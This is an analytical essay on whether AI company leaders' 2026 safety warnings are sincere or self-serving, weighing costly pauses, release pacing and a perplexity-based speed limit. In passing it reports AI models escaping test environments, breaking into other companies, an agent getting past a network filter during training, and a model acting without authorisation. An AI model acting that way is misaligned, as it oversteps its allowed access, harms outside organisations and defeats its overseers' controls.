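The White House has meanwhile made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition. Labs and campaigners use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. The new usage also covers ordinary government chatbots, so a proposal to ban superintelligence could sound like a proposal to ban all AI.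 The public seems unconvinced, since a poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

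## Are the leaders' warnings self-serving, and what do their companies' actions show?

Critics of the labs have suggested several ways a chief executive might gain from warning the public about his own product, from keeping out competitors to selling shares. It helps to look at what his company has given up, because how sincere he sounds won't settle the matter.

### How a warning could pay

The oldest accusation is regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors. This protection can be worth more to them than a subsidy, which would soon attract newcomers who take a share. Each company gains a lot from such a rule while each customer loses only a little, so politicians hear mainly from the companies.

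If a law required $100 million of tests and audits before a company could release an advanced model, Anthropic could pay with about 0.6% of the $16.29 billion it took in during the first half of 2026. A start-up with $200 million in the bank would have to spend half of that.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 why such rules often have sincere supporters too. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers liked the bans because legal sellers had to close. Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* applies this to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. But the head of an AI company could both sincerely worry about safety and profit from regulation.

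Other critics have simpler suspicions. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, saw the warnings as publicity before a share sale. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, suspected that the leading labs wanted to protect their lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that these companies are the frontier, so if they want it to slow down, they can stop.

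### How well the accusations fit

In Karpf's version of the capture argument, Amodei wants the government to require the testing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. This is a fair worry, but the same complaint would apply to any lab head whose company already followed the rules he proposed, and one whose company ignored them would look like a hypocrite.

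A company that wanted a law to protect it would probably seek one federal standard that overrode the states, and immunity from lawsuits for companies that met it. Amodei rejects both in his November outline. His proposed speed limit on self-improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days, would also restrict Anthropic far more than the 14-day wait it has chosen for itself. However, a company risks little by asking for a strict law if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

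Anthropic's prospectus, which could expose the company to lawsuits if it misled investors, lends some support to Burry's suspicion. In September, Amodei told the public that the industry had to slow down. In October, his company told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers write prospectuses to avoid making promises, which may explain the wording, but an investor could reasonably have concluded that nothing would change.

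But the order of events also counts against Burry. Amodei announced Anthropic's longest delay on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading and too late to raise the offering price. His September essay came before the offering, but AI stocks fell after it, so he could hardly have counted on investors to like it.

Whether pacing protects a lead depends on the kind of limit. If everyone has to work at half speed, a follower that is six months behind will end up a year behind. But if everyone has to stop at the same level of capability, the leader gets there first and waits while the follower catches up. Amodei's capability thresholds and the limits OpenAI proposed in November both set a level, so they would usually hold back a leader more than its followers. The exception is a leader that is also first to meet the safety conditions for going further, which is quite likely if it has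 the most safety researchers. Amodei's mandatory wait is more like a speed limit, so it does more to protect a lead.

Lawfare gives the usual reply to Sacks, arguing that no lab paused after the 2023 letter because none could be confident its rivals would follow. Each lab may also have thought it was more careful than the others. The labs' distrust of one another was reasonable. Gizmodo reports that Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a competing AI company a few months later.

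That reply was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, an agreement between the two companies would accomplish a lot. Each has also shown that it can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks.

### Why sincerity doesn't settle it

Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf's main objection is that commercial pressure distorts good intentions in predictable ways, so even a sincere executive shouldn't shape the rules for his own industry. An executive can also revise a voluntary proposal as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

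Karpf's example is the embedded evaluator. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would have the same skills as the staff and analyse the same data. If she earned a fifth of their pay, Karpf expects she would eventually apply for a job there. If she earned as much as they do, he expects the money to come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

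Karpf already assumes that Amodei is honest, so evidence of his honesty can't answer this objection. Amodei concedes part of it in the second essay, where, as Mowshowitz notes, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Karpf and Amodei still disagree about who should write the rules. Karpf doesn't want the industry to do it at all, while Amodei has published a five-part outline of a law.

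Evidence about the leaders' sincerity still matters because people have to decide how much weight to give their warnings. Alberto points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had any power to impose it. Amodei dates his work on the risks of AI to 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. He might have kept believing that AI is risky partly because the belief became useful, but he didn't invent it to sell shares.

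A warning can also be both profitable and true. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits on them. It was better placed than most of its competitors to sell substitutes, and historians still argue about how much that influenced it. Whatever DuPont's motive, CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but the claim still needs separate evidence. The evidence for the July attack didn't depend on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

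### The costly-signal test

A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone who didn't mean the claim would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can infer something about a worker from her degree even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one.

Only a safety measure that costs a company more than it gains from being seen as careful can show that the company values safety itself. Those gains include easier recruitment, friendlier regulators and perhaps a higher share price. A company that cares only about its image would take a measure that costs less than those gains, and so would one that also values safety. Only the second company would take a measure that costs more, and only if the extra cost is less than the value it puts on safety.

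Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to any AI company, and a sincere company values safety itself at another $2 billion. Sincere and insincere companies would both pay $200 million for a safety measure that earned them this reputation, so paying it doesn't show which kind a company is. Only a sincere company would pay $2 billion, and neither would pay $5 billion. Even a large payment is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if the reputation it buys is worth more.

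The test is harder to apply after an incident, because a company whose agents have attacked somebody may have to stop to avoid lawsuits or find the fault, even if it puts no value on safety. Verification matters because a company that nobody checks can get *B* without incurring *C*. It also matters whether competitors kept going, since slowing down hurts a company mostly by letting them get ahead. The test can't show whether the fear is justified, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

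These are the main acts of restraint in 2026:

| Act | Cost | Who verified it | Did an incident or security need force it? | Did rivals gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | Training time | OpenAI's own account | Yes, the attack on Hugging Face | Probably little, since Anthropic also paused some work |
| Anthropic pauses some training and new product features, August | Several weeks of training, and the work of about 150 product engineers | Anthropic's own account | Yes, its models had broken into other organisations | Probably little, since OpenAI also paused some work |
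| Meta delays a Muse model, by September | Unknown | Meta's own account | Probably, since a Muse model had broken into another company | Unknown |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, September | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | OpenAI's own account | Yes, an agent got past network restrictions | Possibly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | One or two months of sales | The public could see the missing release, but not the test results | Yes, the model acted without authorisation in tests | Yes, briefly |
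| Anthropic holds back some new models, autumn | "Costly delays", with no figure | Anthropic's own account | Partly, since the models missed Anthropic's own standards | Probably, since OpenAI released a new flagship |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run, November | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own account | No incident, but partly a security need | Probably, if they kept to their schedules |
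| Anthropic waits 14 days before new models help with research, November | About a week per model, if a new model doubles research speed | Anthropic's own account | No | Very little |

### Restraint after an incident

Both August pauses followed break-ins. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, while Anthropic's had internet access by accident. OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, although Astra, its coming flagship, was not involved in the attack. The company therefore did somewhat more than repair the system that had failed. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

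Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This was better than a fixed period, because a company can let two weeks pass without fixing anything.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Three weeks later, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, so he seems to have been right about OpenAI's controls. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most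 capable models. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company did this without knowing whether other labs were working to comparable standards.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company cited the need to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Cancelling a finished flagship model is expensive, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days earlier. But a company that cared about safety only for the sake of its reputation might have made the same decision, because customers might have abandoned a model that exceeded its instructions, and a second attack on an outside company would have been a disaster for OpenAI. OpenAI also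 kept selling the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

Meta's delay is the hardest to judge because outsiders don't know how long it was or when the release was planned, so they can't estimate what Meta gave up. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September, while arguing against a coordinated slowdown. Meta had disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model got onto the internet during a badly configured security test and broke into another company.

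The table omits Google and xAI because, as far as the public record shows, neither had announced a comparable safety delay. According to KTVU, Google admitted on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and published three break-ins of its own in July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Like a safety delay, publishing bad news before a reporter finds it can hurt a company, so doing it is modest evidence that the company's warnings are sincere.

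### Restraint without an incident

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run does best on the test. The company moved the start from November to January and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens had already moved. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that smaller research projects are continuing.

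The six weeks Anthropic has given up are nearly half as long as the longest lead any model has held since GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, but the longest any later model has led is a little over three months.

This is hard to put in dollars. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $380 million at the early 2026 revenue rate. The loss would be larger if customers left for good, or smaller if the company sold the spare computing time. For comparison, a reputation for caution that raised the proceeds of the November share sale by half a per cent would have brought in about $400 million. The delay came too late to affect that sale, but it could still help Anthropic recruit staff, please regulators or sell more shares later. So the cost may not have exceeded *B*.

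The delay also partly serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The company is using the time to build restricted computing clusters that make its models and research methods harder to steal, and any company with valuable secrets would want that protection. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they have to take Anthropic's word that it had planned to start in November. Since the listing, though, shareholders could sue if the company misled them about something this important, which makes the claim more credible than it would have been a year earlier.

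The scope of the hold on new releases is less clear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Sambad English refers to "some" models that had missed Anthropic's standards. Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of one model while testing continued, which goes further than delaying a release. Yet on 9 November it had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with better coding and reasoning. Outsiders don't know how much more capable the withheld models are, so they can't tell how much Anthropic is losing by withholding them.

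The 14-day wait is such a small burden that a company interested only in publicity would probably adopt it too. Sambad English calls the wait an experiment.

Anthropic has revised safety promises before having to act on them, so its promises are weaker evidence of its commitment to safety than the sacrifices it has already made. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time a model reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 in May 2025, the company had published ASL-4 capability thresholds but not the detailed warning signs it had also promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy. It also dropped its pledge to pause without ever having had to act on it.

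### Did the pace change?

Nothing in the public record shows that AI progress slowed in 2026. Epoch AI, whose index combines the results of many tests into a single score, put the growth of the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. But these figures end in early September, too soon for the pauses to have had much effect.

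Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, so the gap between versions didn't grow. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its customers still waited less than three months for the next flagship.

The new model was also better and cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI sells the model, but Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, also rates it much higher, at 62 on its Intelligence Index compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Changes to the index could explain part of that gap.

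InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters in response, but it still released the model about two months after pausing its training.

The pauses may still have had an effect, since progress might have been even faster without them. It is too early to see any effect from Anthropic's pretraining delay, because the delayed model won't begin training until January 2027 at the earliest.

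### Perplexity as a speedometer

Outsiders can learn little from release dates about the models a lab has not released. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that can be used before a model is released. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the perplexity of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into products.

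A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text it hasn't trained on and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Lower scores are better on both measures. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4, the same as if it had given equal probabilities to four possible tokens each time.

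OpenAI measures this on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. The last column converts each score into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
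| The OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

By this measure, OpenAI sped up in the year of the pauses. Mowshowitz points out that its base models barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2, and that an unreleased model is further ahead. Pachocki acknowledges a "steep acceleration in 2026", which he attributes mostly to earlier research and investment in computing, and partly to automation. But he thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

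The same figures show why perplexity can't be the only measure. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly because they learned to reason step by step, which doesn't lower perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki also says that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models get closer to it, small improvements in the score will represent larger gains in ability, so ability could be growing faster even if the score improves at a steady rate. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly due to measurement error, but doubts this himself.

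Comparing labs is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently, and a longer token is harder to guess. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead. Microsoft could compare its model directly only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and the two companies split text the same way. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that other outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores, because the scores come from its internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

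Pachocki wants labs to agree not to go beyond a certain level until they can understand and monitor their models better, for instance with a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Until OpenAI names a number, it can support the limit without giving anything up.

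Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because rivals can now see where it stands. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. No incident or law forced OpenAI to publish them. But the company may be promoting a measure on which it does well. A fixed limit would stop OpenAI first if it is ahead, but would stop its competitors if it is behind. Only the other labs' scores could show whether it is ahead, and of those labs, only Microsoft had published any.

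Anthropic may have a legal reason for its silence. Mowshowitz says it was in a quiet period until 14 December because of its share sale, and that if it published the figures, investors could ask why they weren't in the prospectus. He still wants Anthropic to publish them. Anthropic called for pacing, but if he is right about the law, going public has made it harder, at least for a while, for the company to show how fast it is moving.

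### Safety spending and testing time

Even less information is available about what the labs spend on safety. No leading lab is known to publish a total that outsiders could check or compare. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't separate training from research in its computing costs, let alone show how much goes to safety.

Staff numbers are the best substitute, but they need careful interpretation. In August, Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, so some of them were doing work that any software company needs. The later group of more than 100 went to alignment, monitoring and safeguards as well as security. Neither announcement gave the share of the company's researchers involved, or how many will stay once training resumes. According to Mathur, Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a lot of work, but fixing 18,000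 minor bugs could matter less than fixing one serious flaw.

Figures for testing time are just as scattered. OpenAI's testers had about a week with GPT-4o in 2024. Anthropic waits at least 14 days before using a new model to help with research, but that doesn't show how long the tests take or how many people run them. OpenAI hasn't said how much its September pause cost, and Meta hasn't said how late Muse was.

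Outsiders could answer many of these questions if they knew four dates for each model: when pretraining began, when it ended, when staff first used the model, and when customers first could. They could then measure training speed, internal speed and release speed separately. Labs normally publish only the last date. An embedded evaluator could confirm the other three without revealing how the company built the model, although competitors would learn from the dates how far along the company was.
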